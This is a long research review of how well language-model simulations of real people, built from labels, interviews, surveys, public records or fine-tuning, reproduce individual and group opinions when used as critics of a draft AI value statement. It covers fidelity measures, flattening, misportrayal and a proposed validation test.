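| Institutional record | Years of votes, speeches and documents | Heavy data processing; few people have such a record |
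| Fine-tuning | Further training on many people's answers | All of that data, plus training a model |

Park and colleagues compared several of these levels on the same people. Each participant spent two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study, and generated follow-up questions with GPT-4o. Participants began by telling the story of their lives. They also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played games for small sums of money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

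Participants received $60 for the first round and $30 for the second. If everyone the recruitment firm counted received both amounts, the total was about $119,000 before bonuses and fees. The researchers spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and promised to honour deletion requests for 25 years. The terms of consent allow only academic use, so a developer that wanted simulations to review its constitution would have to recruit its own people.

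A shorter interview might be enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the advantage over a demographic label. Accuracy was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries, so what people say seems to matter much more than how they phrase it. But a random fifth of a long conversation still touches on many subjects, whereas a 24-minute interview about work and money might reveal nothing about how someone feels about dying.

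### What "85% accurate" means

The study is best known for a figure from an earlier version. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that the simulations reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This is easily misread as the simulations getting 85% of the answers right.

People do not always answer surveys consistently. Out of 1,000 answers, the participants repeated about 795 when asked again. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, the interview-based simulations matched 694 of the original answers. They matched 87% as many answers as the participants did themselves, but still got 306 of the 1,000 wrong.

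Another version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both together and 74% for demographic labels. The interviews date from 2024, so these changes must come from the models and the analysis. The current version reports plain accuracy, from which the last two columns here follow by arithmetic:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct GSS answers | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the way from commonest answer to own consistency |
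|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written profile | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic label | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Guessing the most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the person, would score 75% on the scale that produced the famous figure. Demographic labels and self-written profiles barely improve on that. Interviews and surveys each close about half the remaining gap, and together they close two-thirds.

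To avoid giving the model the answers, the researchers removed the question they were predicting from the survey data and excluded 27 GSS questions that closely resembled something in the interview. The interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on its general knowledge of people. A critic built from an interview will often have to do the same when it reads a draft statement.

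Thin grounding also makes simulated people's views too predictable from their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 among simulations built from demographic labels, and 0.38 among those built from both interviews and surveys. A simulated conservative built only from a label tends to be conservative about everything. The simulations' answers also varied less, with 70% of the real spread for labels and 87% for the combined data. This loss of variety, called flattening, makes a reviewer less likely to hear from, for example, a religious conservative who wants patients to decide for themselves.

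Richer data didn't improve the simulations' predictions in the money games. None of these simulations predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. If a simulated critic threatens to stop using the assistant, drafters shouldn't treat the threat as a forecast.

Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. A fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They collected the data before either company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

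### Whether richer data captures the person

The simulations in this study are digital twins, which are critics or respondents each built from one real, identified person's data. Their appeal depends on individual fidelity, or how closely a simulation matches the person it stands for. Ahn and colleagues argue that the usual accuracy scores can't measure this, because a simulation that gives the average answer for everyone can score well without reflecting anything specific to the individual.

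Their test separates an answer into the average answer, the person's general tendency to answer high or low, their view on the particular question, and noise. Suppose a survey asks how far relatives should help decide about a dying patient's care, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 60. The patient's daughter answers 90, then 80 a month later. Her stable difference from the average is around 25 points, and the five-point variation either way is noise. If she tends to answer every question five points higher than most people, the remaining 20 points reflect her view on this particular question. A digital twin has to capture those 20 points to be useful as a stand-in for her.

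The researchers applied this to four public datasets of human answers and model predictions. They first let the average answer compete with the simulations, and it was more accurate in all four, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. They then subtracted the average from both the real and the simulated answers and measured how well the differences lined up:

> score = [correlation between (person's answer − average answer) and (simulated answer − average answer)]²

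A score of 100% would mean the simulated differences rose and fell exactly with the real ones. The scores ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. The highest came from predictions by GPT-3, a 2020 model, on four questions from an American election survey.

Noise limits what any method could achieve, so the researchers used a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. In that dataset, 61.2% of the variation around the average was stable, and nearly all of that (54.8 percentage points) was specific to the question. The simulation recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers.

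More information about a person helped. In another dataset, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, scored 0.10% with no information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full record of earlier survey answers. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The low scores may be partly due to how models use the records. A standard statistical method, which had the same records and could also learn from other people's answers to the question, scored 9.00%.

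On ten questions about whether people supported particular policies, the paper's simulation recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part, compared with less than 1% on the other questions. A draft statement of AI values is more like a policy proposal than most of those other questions were, so a critic with good survey data may do better than the overall figure of a tenth suggests.

The two studies agree that simulations with thin grounding predict individuals poorly. On the personality test, Park and colleagues' demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real scores, but their average error was the same as if they had given everyone the average score. On the GSS, their answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the person's own answers only 61% of the time.

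The findings conflict on simulations grounded in detailed information about a person. With interviews and surveys combined, the simulations matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation's answers 64% of the time. They also beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. A simulation that only repeated typical answers couldn't do either. Ahn and colleagues instead tested personas drawn from survey records, using mostly older models and different questions, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

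Academic researchers could settle the disagreement without recruiting anyone, because Park and colleagues give them access to both the real and the simulated answers. They could subtract the averages and compute the same score. The evidence so far suggests that a model can learn something about a person's attitudes from an interview or a long survey, but very little from a demographic label. Both studies also scored answers to set questions, whereas a critic has to write down a reason.

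### Public records and further training

Some people have stated their views in public for years, so a reviewer can build a critic without interviewing them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) does this for 138 Swiss members of parliament from six parties. It turns their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023 into networks that link each document to the policies it discusses, the people those policies affect and how the member voted. For each new bill, the simulated member looks up the relevant part of its network and writes a position.

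A mediator model then drafts a joint statement for the party. Under separate headings, each simulated member writes what the statement gets right about their position, what it leaves out and what it distorts, and also says in one sentence how far they agree with it. The mediator revises the statement using this feedback, over five rounds. A reviewer of AI values could use the same feedback form unchanged, since it lets critics say when they are satisfied as well as when they object.

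On bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the resulting statements usually satisfied more of a party's internal factions than its own press release did. The improvement was clear on 10 of 12 bills for the Social Democrats, but on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But the simulated members themselves judged who was satisfied, and a party may write its press release to project unity.

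Gudiño-Rosero also compared the simulated members with what the real members had said about the same bills. A model rated each press release twice, once from the member's older record and once from transcripts of the member's new speeches. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.22 for the People's Party. Since a model produced both sets, even the higher correlation doesn't show what the members thought of the press releases. The lower one suggests that the same method can build decent critics for one political camp and poor ones for another.

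The system also tied each simulated member's position to the real member's recorded vote, so it had to explain a stance rather than predict it. Critics of a value document would lack this advantage, and most people affected by an AI system have no voting record. Charities, churches and patients' groups do publish position papers, which could easily serve as the basis for a critic, but that critic would represent the organisation's views and perhaps not those of its members.

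Fine-tuning simulated stakeholders on old survey answers may not help them much as critics, because a draft statement is always a new question. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. It reached 75.2% on the GSS, the best result in the study, but it had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on 170 social science studies, which scored 7.57% on those studies but only 0.73% on 40 new ones, where untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%. Researchers have also tried training models on people's written critiques instead.

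### One critic at two levels of grounding

The difference that grounding makes is easiest to see on a single draft. The sentence is still "In end-of-life questions the assistant treats the patient's own wishes as decisive, whatever the family wants." Everything else in this example is invented. A critic with only a label might get this prompt:

> You are a daughter from a culture where families decide together. Read the sentence and give your strongest objection. If you have none, say so.

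It might return:

> *Invented objection, label only:* In our culture, family comes first. A decision about a dying parent belongs to everyone who loves her. An assistant that listens to only one of us disrespects our elders and divides us when we most need each other.

For the second critic, the reviewer has interviewed a real woman who fits the label. She said this about her father's death:

> My brother did all the talking, because he's the eldest. I was the one who sat with Dad at night. He told me he wanted to come home, but he would never have contradicted his son in front of the doctors.

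The prompt includes the whole transcript, and its instructions ask for evidence:

> Read the sentence as this woman would. Say what she would accept, what she would object to and what she would find missing. After each point, copy the words from the interview that support it, or write "guess". Do not mention her background unless she does.

The result might be:

> *Invented objection, interview:* I agree that it should be up to him. But which wishes? In the daytime my father said he'd do whatever my brother thought best, and at night he told me he wanted to go home. ("He would never have contradicted his son in front of the doctors.") Your assistant would go by whatever he said out loud. It should find out whether he's had a chance to talk to someone alone. (Guess.)

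The first critic, prompted with the label, defended family authority, as outsiders might expect such a woman to do. She would push the drafters to give relatives more say. The second, prompted with the interview, spoke as a daughter who had watched relatives use that authority to silence her father, and she would make the drafters ask how freely the patient spoke. Running the label prompt another fifty times would probably produce fifty versions of the first critic's objection.

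The second critic has drawbacks beyond the fee and the two hours. The transcript describes how the woman's brother behaved at a deathbed, and he never agreed to be described. The model may also rely too heavily on one vivid story, since what she felt about her father may not be what she wants for her mother. But the words copied from the transcript let the drafters see which parts of an objection come from the interview and which are guesses. They can also show the objection to the woman and ask whether she would make it.

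## Checking a simulated critique against the real person's

A drafter learns more by having the woman write her own critique before showing her the objection generated from her interview, and then comparing the two. If she is instead shown the objection and asked whether she would make it, she is reacting to something she has already read. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 462 people in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They trained models to write the critique a particular person would have written of a draft group statement. They call such a model a digital representative, meaning a digital twin that takes one person's place in a collective decision.

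Both models are versions of Chinchilla, from 2022, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2023 workshop version of the paper. The scores are therefore out of date, but the design is still worth copying, with some fixes.

### Learning from other people's critiques

The critiques came from 1,662 rounds of the Habermas Machine experiments, in groups of three to five people. The dataset covers 2,290 participants and 6,872 opinions and critiques, about three of each per person.

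A model wrote each critique from the question, the person's opinion on it and the draft statement. When Jarrett and colleagues added other information, the person's opinions and critiques on other questions helped most. Demographic details helped much less, and added almost nothing once the model had the person's other writing.

The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to give a higher probability to the critiques people had actually written. The larger model performed best after only ten training steps, when it had seen at most 1,280 critiques. That isn't much material for learning how individuals differ, so the training may mostly have taught the model what participants' critiques generally look like. The published examples are short, informal and often approving.

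Training used 1,828 people and 1,332 rounds, which left 462 people and 330 rounds for testing. No person or question appeared in both sets, so a model couldn't score well by repeating what other people had said about the same question. The models weren't trained on the "held out" test participants, but the prompt did include those participants' earlier writing.

### Matching the words or matching the outcome

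Jarrett and colleagues compare two standards for a good representative. Under the clone standard, the model has to write what the person would write. Under the outcome standard, the procedure has to reach a result with the model that is worth as much to the person as the result it would reach if they took part themselves.

In symbols, let x be everything the critic has read and u the critique. Then π\*(u | x) is the probability that the real person writes u after reading x, and π̃(u | x) is the probability that the model does. A clone satisfies

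> π̃(u | x) = π\*(u | x), for every x and every u

For the outcome standard, let ω be the final statement that the mediator returns and g(ω) the value the person places on it. The mediator's output can vary from run to run, so the comparison uses averages, written E:

> E[g(ω)] when the model writes the critique = E[g(ω)] when the person writes it

The researchers call this representational equivalence. Their full definition requires it to hold for every member of the group and every mediator in a chosen set.

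The clone standard is too strict because it requires a model to reproduce spelling, tone and anecdotes that make no difference to the result. It can also be too weak because no model matches a person exactly, and one small error in an otherwise close match can lead the mediator to make a very different revision. In a longer procedure, the next critique would then respond to a different draft, and the errors would build up.

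Suppose the daughter's critique of the end-of-life sentence asks the assistant to find out whether her mother wants the family to decide. She would give a revised statement 8 out of 10 if it included this and 3 if it didn't. When she writes the critique herself, the mediator includes her request four times out of five, so her average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. One model makes the same request in stiff, formal prose, and the mediator includes it just as often. That model is a poor clone, but its average is also 7. Another model copies her spelling and her story about the hospital but words the request so vaguely that the mediator includes it only one time in five. Its average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. (All of these numbers are invented.)

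The paper proves that every exact clone also meets the outcome standard, and that some models meet it without being clones. The proof constructs a model that always gets the relevant content right but writes in a single fixed style. The clone standard is therefore too weak only for imperfect copies, which include every real model.

To turn the outcome standard into a score, the researchers take the largest gap between the two averages across all the mediators and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. In the experiment, they used one mediator and one way of estimating value. The procedure also ended soon after the critiques, so there were no later rounds in which errors could build up.

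### What the models wrote

One participant had discussed a tax on large fortunes. In their real critique, they accepted that some tax of this kind should be compulsory but repeated their earlier warning that wealthy people would leave if it was too severe.

Without fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter model's critique questioned whether the tax was needed at all and suggested helping people on low incomes find jobs. The smaller model's critique objected to the government's reasoning. After fine-tuning, the smaller model's critique only expressed agreement with the statement, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger model's critique also expressed agreement, but added that "the tax should not be so severe as to make people leave the country".

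The last of these is very close to the real critique, but the participant introduced the warning with "as I said earlier", so it was probably already in the opinion given to the model. The model picked the right point to repeat, which the versions without fine-tuning failed to do, but it may not have predicted anything that the participant hadn't already said.

Across the 462 people, fine-tuning raised the probability that the models gave to the real critiques. Jarrett and colleagues also had a large version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, compare simulated critiques with real ones. Fine-tuning and using a larger model both improved the results. In further comparisons, critiques from the larger fine-tuned model scored almost as well as the participants' own.

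### One critic replaced, then all of them

The researchers then passed the simulated critiques to the mediator and compared the revised statement with the one it had produced from the real critiques. They replaced one randomly chosen member's critique in some runs and the whole group's in others. To score the results, they used a small model to predict how much each replaced participant would agree with the new statement, and they had PaLM 2 judge the new statement against the original one.

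| | One critique replaced | All critiques replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted agreement, models without fine-tuning | Significantly lower | Significantly lower |
| Predicted agreement, fine-tuned models | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| PaLM 2's verdict, small model without fine-tuning | 13% below the ceiling | 30% below the ceiling |
| PaLM 2's verdict, large fine-tuned model | About the same as the other models | Notably better than the other models |

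The ceiling is the score the original statement gets when compared with itself. When the researchers replaced one critique, PaLM 2 could hardly distinguish the worst model's results from the best model's. Jarrett and colleagues attributed this to the mediator, which they observed "disregards outlier critiques". The mediator tends to leave out a critique that differs sharply from the others in the group, so it matters little whether a good or bad model wrote it.

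Dilution may be a simpler explanation. The groups averaged about four members, so the mediator still had about three real critiques, everyone's real opinions and the original draft. If each critique contributed equally, replacing one would account for about a quarter of the 30% difference, and the actual figure was 13%. The scores may not add up so neatly, but dilution could explain much of the result even if the mediator ignored no one.

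The outlier finding can be true even though Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave minorities extra weight. They measured the influence of everyone on the less popular side of a question, while an outlier may be the only person to raise a point. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the minority's influence holds only on average, so it may have disappeared in some groups. An irrelevant critique from a weak model is also an outlier, and a mediator should ignore it. The experiment doesn't show whether the mediator treats a serious but unusual objection any better.

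That case matters most for a review of AI values. The ventilator user may be the only person in her group who mentions missing care. If the mediator drops her point whether she or a model writes it, a model that leaves it out still fully meets the outcome standard. A reviewer looking for new objections should therefore compare the simulated and real critiques directly, and use the outcome standard only to check the revised draft.

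Outcomes can also look good for reasons unrelated to representation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speak for simulated people in groups of five that divided a budget among four AI policy priorities. In one experiment with Gemini models, the group's budget scored 75 out of 100 for how closely it matched what the represented person wanted. Budgets from groups in which that person had no agent scored 69, so taking part added only six points. The predicted losses in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment need a similar baseline, because a revised statement that nearly everyone likes will score well for someone even if their critic said nothing useful.

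### Models judging models

No participant in the study by Jarrett and colleagues read a simulated critique or a statement based on one. Instead, a 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla model predicted their agreement. It came from the same line of research as the mediator, so the two may misjudge people in similar ways. The researchers concede that a representative's fidelity is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement" and recommend that later studies ask people.

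The problem persists with newer judges. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether various group statements represented each user's recorded views better than a baseline statement did. For statements written under an instruction to be specific, the GPT model preferred the new statement in 26% of clear verdicts and the Claude model in 87%. The test covered only ten deliberations, but a reviewer who used only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion that the other contradicted.

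A judge can also be consistent without being right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that models tend to favor their own writing, and cites a study in which two small models used as judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human raters' scores. High agreement with people helps only if they are the people whose judgment is being predicted. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time about which answer suited a user better. The annotators were nine computer science graduate students working from the users' profiles, so the users themselves might have disagreed with them.

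### The opinion was already there

Every digital representative in the study worked from an opinion that the person had just written on the same question, so none of them represented someone absent from the discussion. Predicting a critique from that opinion is much easier than predicting the opinion itself. In a value review, this would mean that the daughter had already told the drafters how she thinks families should make end-of-life decisions, and the model only had to apply her view to a particular sentence.

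Results from *Habermolt* suggest that a model fills in its own view where the user hasn't given one. The paper's agents could write an opinion on a new subject from a general memory of their user, or interview the user about the subject first. Opinions written from memory were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and similar opinions can still be accurate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, where models also had to supply the starting opinions, support for resuming a construction project ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% among the real citizens.

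Jarrett and colleagues want to use simulated groups for a narrower purpose, to test new mediators cheaply before using them with people. Reusing opinions that people have already written does no harm there. They explicitly do not advocate using the models as substitutes for human accountability in real decisions, and they say that anyone who builds something with such simulations must evaluate it with real people. They also warn that the models reproduce people's biases and were not trained to be factual.

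### A test for a review team

Tessler and colleagues have made public the opinions and critiques from the Habermas Machine experiments, so a team can practise the test on them. The team then needs to repeat the test with its own draft statements and the kinds of people those statements affect.

The held-out people should come from the groups that the simulated critics will represent, with several from each of the most important situations, such as living on a ventilator. The team collects the same kinds of grounding data from them that it will have in the real review. Whoever writes the persona prompts must not see these people's critiques or the test statements beforehand, because adjusting a prompt until its output resembles a known critique is a form of training. If the critics will represent people who have contributed before, the team can hold out some of each person's critiques instead.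 *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) does something similar for role-playing chatbots, by training a separate simulator for each user and testing it on sessions left out of training.

Each person writes a critique of the draft before seeing any model's output. Some critique it again two weeks later, to show how much their own objections vary. The team then generates two simulated critiques for each person, giving the model that person's opinion on the subject for only one of them. Comparing the two shows how much the simulation depends on having already asked the person for their opinion.

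A simulated critique is only impressive if it does better than cheaper substitutes, so the team should put these through the same comparison:

| Substitute for the person's critique | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Their earlier opinion, pasted in unchanged | Whether the critic adds anything to what they had already said |
| A real critique by someone else in the same group | Whether the critic reflects the person or only the group |
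| A critique by a model that knows nothing about them | Whether the grounding data helped |
| "I agree with this statement" | Whether any critique was needed to get a good revision |

Comparing the simulation with a model given no information about the person guards against the problem Ahn and colleagues described, in which a simulation scores well just by being typical. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem in many models' predictions of people's personality scores.

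If the review uses a mediator, the team should run it several times on each set of critiques, including the real ones, to measure how much the revised statement varies when the critiques stay the same. In some runs the team should replace one person's critique with a simulated one, and in others the whole group's. The critiques should be of similar length, because Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the group when instructed to write more. Replacing the whole group carries a further risk because, according to *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups made up entirely of simulated people reach agreement too often.

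The person being simulated should be the main judge of how well the simulated critique matches their own. A review team could follow *HumanLM* (2026), in which 111 people wrote their own response to an online post, then rated three simulated responses, shown in random order, for similarity to it. The best model won 41% of these comparisons, when chance would give it a third. A model can win with a poor match if the other two are worse, so the team should also ask the person which of their points are missing and which simulated points they would never make. If the statement is revised, the person should rank the versions without knowing which critiques produced them.

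Asking people only whether they approve of a simulated critique would be too lenient. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better than their own words. People may approve of a critique because it is fluent, even if it makes points they had never thought of. Waiting for people to complain would be worse. On the *Habermolt* site, only 8 of 91 users ever corrected an opinion their agent had submitted.

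Outsiders can do some of the checking. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) shows judges a user's past messages and asks which of two responses the real user wrote. This tests the clone standard, but a model could pass by imitating someone's style while getting their objection wrong. Outsiders are more useful for identifying which of the person's points appear in the simulated critique. A model could do this instead once the team has checked its verdicts against those of the people concerned.

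The team also needs enough people. If 24 out of 40 prefer their simulated critic to the one that knew nothing about them, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two critics were equally good. With 120 out of 200, the chance falls below 1%. Results for a small group such as ventilator users will remain uncertain, so the team should read those critiques one by one. The team should also give the drafters the real objections that everyone in the test wrote, however well the simulated critics perform.

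## Checking whether simulated groups resemble real ones

Drafters can compare a critic with a real person only if that person has agreed to take part. In most reviews, many critics will represent people nobody has interviewed, so drafters also need to know whether the whole set resembles the group it represents, which is called group fidelity. This doesn't depend on individual fidelity, since most of a set of fifty critics could misrepresent the individuals they simulate and the set could still have the right mixture of views.

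Simulated critics can misportray a group by speaking for it as outsiders imagine it, or flatten it by losing the variety described earlier. Suppose a reviewer generates fifty objections to the end-of-life sentence from simulated ventilator users. If most of them dwell on the misery of living on a machine, they may be repeating how healthy people imagine that life. If all fifty warn about pressure to die, the set leaves out users whose main complaint is that doctors won't let them refuse treatment.

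### Why models would make these mistakes

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces both faults to training. Models learn from online text, which rarely records who wrote it. A blind woman complaining about her rent has no reason to mention that she is blind. When the words "blind person" appear, the writer may well be a sighted relative or a journalist. A persona prompt that names a group therefore draws on writing about the group, much of it by outsiders.

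Their explanation of flattening is that training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, so rarer answers lose out. This can't be the whole story. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose 70% of writers give answer A to a question and 30% give answer B. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

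> L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 0.93 when q is 0.95. A model that overestimates the share of people who give the most common answer has a higher loss, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true proportions.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the problem to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training rewards answers people rate highly, so a model gains by always giving the best-rated one. They compared 13 models before and after tuning on questions that real people had answered. The more people disagreed, the less the tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.94. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, it raised scores by up to 40 points.

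Tuning stopped helping at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split between all the options. With two options, 0.8 is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divided questions, tuning made the models worse at predicting people's answers, and a draft statement contested enough to need a review could easily fall in that range. Using an untuned model wouldn't help, because the best one scored only 15.90 on the benchmark, compared with 40.80 for the best tuned model.

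Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations, because all four of their models had been tuned in some way. One of them, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on examples that its makers had stripped of moralising, and it also flattened groups. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general-purpose tuning amplifies the flattening, which fits the view that both stages contribute.

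### Members, outsiders and models

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues needed to know how outsiders imagine members of a group. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they thought a member would. The researchers gave four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) the prompt "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America."

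Everyone wrote free-form answers, and the researchers deleted explicit identity words before comparing them. They then tested whether a model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders' on six measures, including shared vocabulary, similarity of meaning and position on a five-point scale. The table shows how many comparisons found the model's answers significantly closer to the outsiders'.

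| Persona | "What is it like to be…?" (24 comparisons) | Political opinions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, models also sounded more like outsiders for Generation Z in 27 comparisons and for women in 26. The six measures all use the same answers, so the 23 findings out of 24 are not independent. Even so, the result held for people with impaired vision and non-binary people on both kinds of question.

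The researchers think a group is at risk of being misrepresented when outsiders mention its identity more often than members do. White Americans rarely mention being white, while people of other races may have reason to mention their race. Other people often discuss blind and non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote, "My perspectives are rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me." A critic built from the label "ventilator user" could easily make the same mistake and relate every sentence of a value document to the ventilator.

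The effect didn't appear in annotation tasks, where people of different races, and models portraying them, judged whether messages were toxic, or people of different genders, and models portraying them, rewrote text more positively. Identity made very little difference to people's or models' answers in these tasks. A reviewer who only asks critics to mark each sentence acceptable or unacceptable might see no misportrayal until the critics have to give reasons.

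All four models also gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, the two GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When asked about being non-binary, models repeatedly mentioned how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. Some real participants described more complicated experiences, such as using both "he" and "they".

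Wang and colleagues tried a remedy for each fault. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers partway toward what Black men and women had written, except for Llama-2's answers for Black men. White-sounding names helped less. Names don't signal traits such as using a ventilator, so this remedy can't help simulate many of the groups a value review needs.

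To address flattening, the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random. Its vocabulary became as varied as people's only at 1.4, when the text had turned to nonsense, and it still fell short on the three other measures of variety.

### What newer models change

*SimBench* combines 20 sets of real answers from surveys and experiments, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model predicts what percentage of a group chose each option. If P is the real distribution, Q the prediction and U an even split between the options, then

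> score = 100 × (1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U))

D is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores 0. (To keep the scores stable, the researchers replace the lower distance with its average over the dataset.)

In an invented example, 60% of families accept the end-of-life sentence, 30% want it changed and 10% reject it. A model predicts 90%, 10% and 0%. Thirty of every 100 predicted answers would have to change to match the families' answers, compared with about 27 for an even split, so the model scores −12.5. It identified the most popular answer but missed most of the dissent the reviewer was looking for.

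Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer made no meaningful difference. Among eight models, scores correlated strongly with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that models released since then would produce better simulations.

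Later tests complicate that. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, to build a digital twin of each participant in three of its surveys. The surveys ran between January and April 2026, and the smallest had 3,398 twins, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Twins with similar profiles could answer differently, which should have helped to preserve variety. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions.

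The twins severely flattened the range of opinion. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that on 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys. In one question, 35% of Americans said that "stands up for what he believes in" described Donald Trump not too well or not at all well, but no twin gave either answer. The errors were not always towards moderation. For example, 98% of twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of people.

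*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found that three frontier models distorted the spread of answers more than a smaller Qwen model did. In one experiment, every simulated person within a condition gave the same answer. The paper promotes its own competing model, which did best.

Differences in how the tests ask the question may explain part of the conflict with *SimBench*. Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to state percentages for a whole group, while Pew's twins answered one at a time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models describe a group's distribution better than they simulate it. A reviewer who wants a rough idea of how divided a group is should therefore ask for percentages rather than generate a hundred critics and count their answers.

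Unlike Wang and colleagues' study, none of these tests included outsiders' imitations of the group. They can therefore show that a simulated group is wrong, but not whether it is wrong in the way outsiders would be. The evidence on misportrayal in that strict sense still comes from 2023 models.

### Cultural perspectives

The simplest cultural critic is a model given a country prompt, which tells it to answer as someone from a named country. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from several countries, was an early resource for testing this. *SimBench* includes it along with regional surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. GlobalOpinionQA gives group totals rather than each person's answers, so it can test whether a model matches the average and spread of a country's answers, but it doesn't record why people answered as they did.

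Models do comparatively well on standard opinion questions, including Afrobarometer's. But Hu and colleagues asked every question in English, so a good score doesn't show that a simulated critic prompted in Bengali would resemble people in Dhaka. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* cites a 2024 test on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion and politics. In that test, accuracy was much lower for non-Western populations and people who don't speak English.

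A simulated group can match the real group's average answer to each question without combining the answers as real people do. In one country, people who think children should obey their parents might also want families to decide about medical treatment, while in another the two views might be only weakly related. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, a 2026 study found that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Simulated critics need these correlations because an objection usually combines several views. The woman in the earlier example valued her family's involvement and also resented her brother's authority, and a critic that treats those attitudes as opposites could not have produced her objection.

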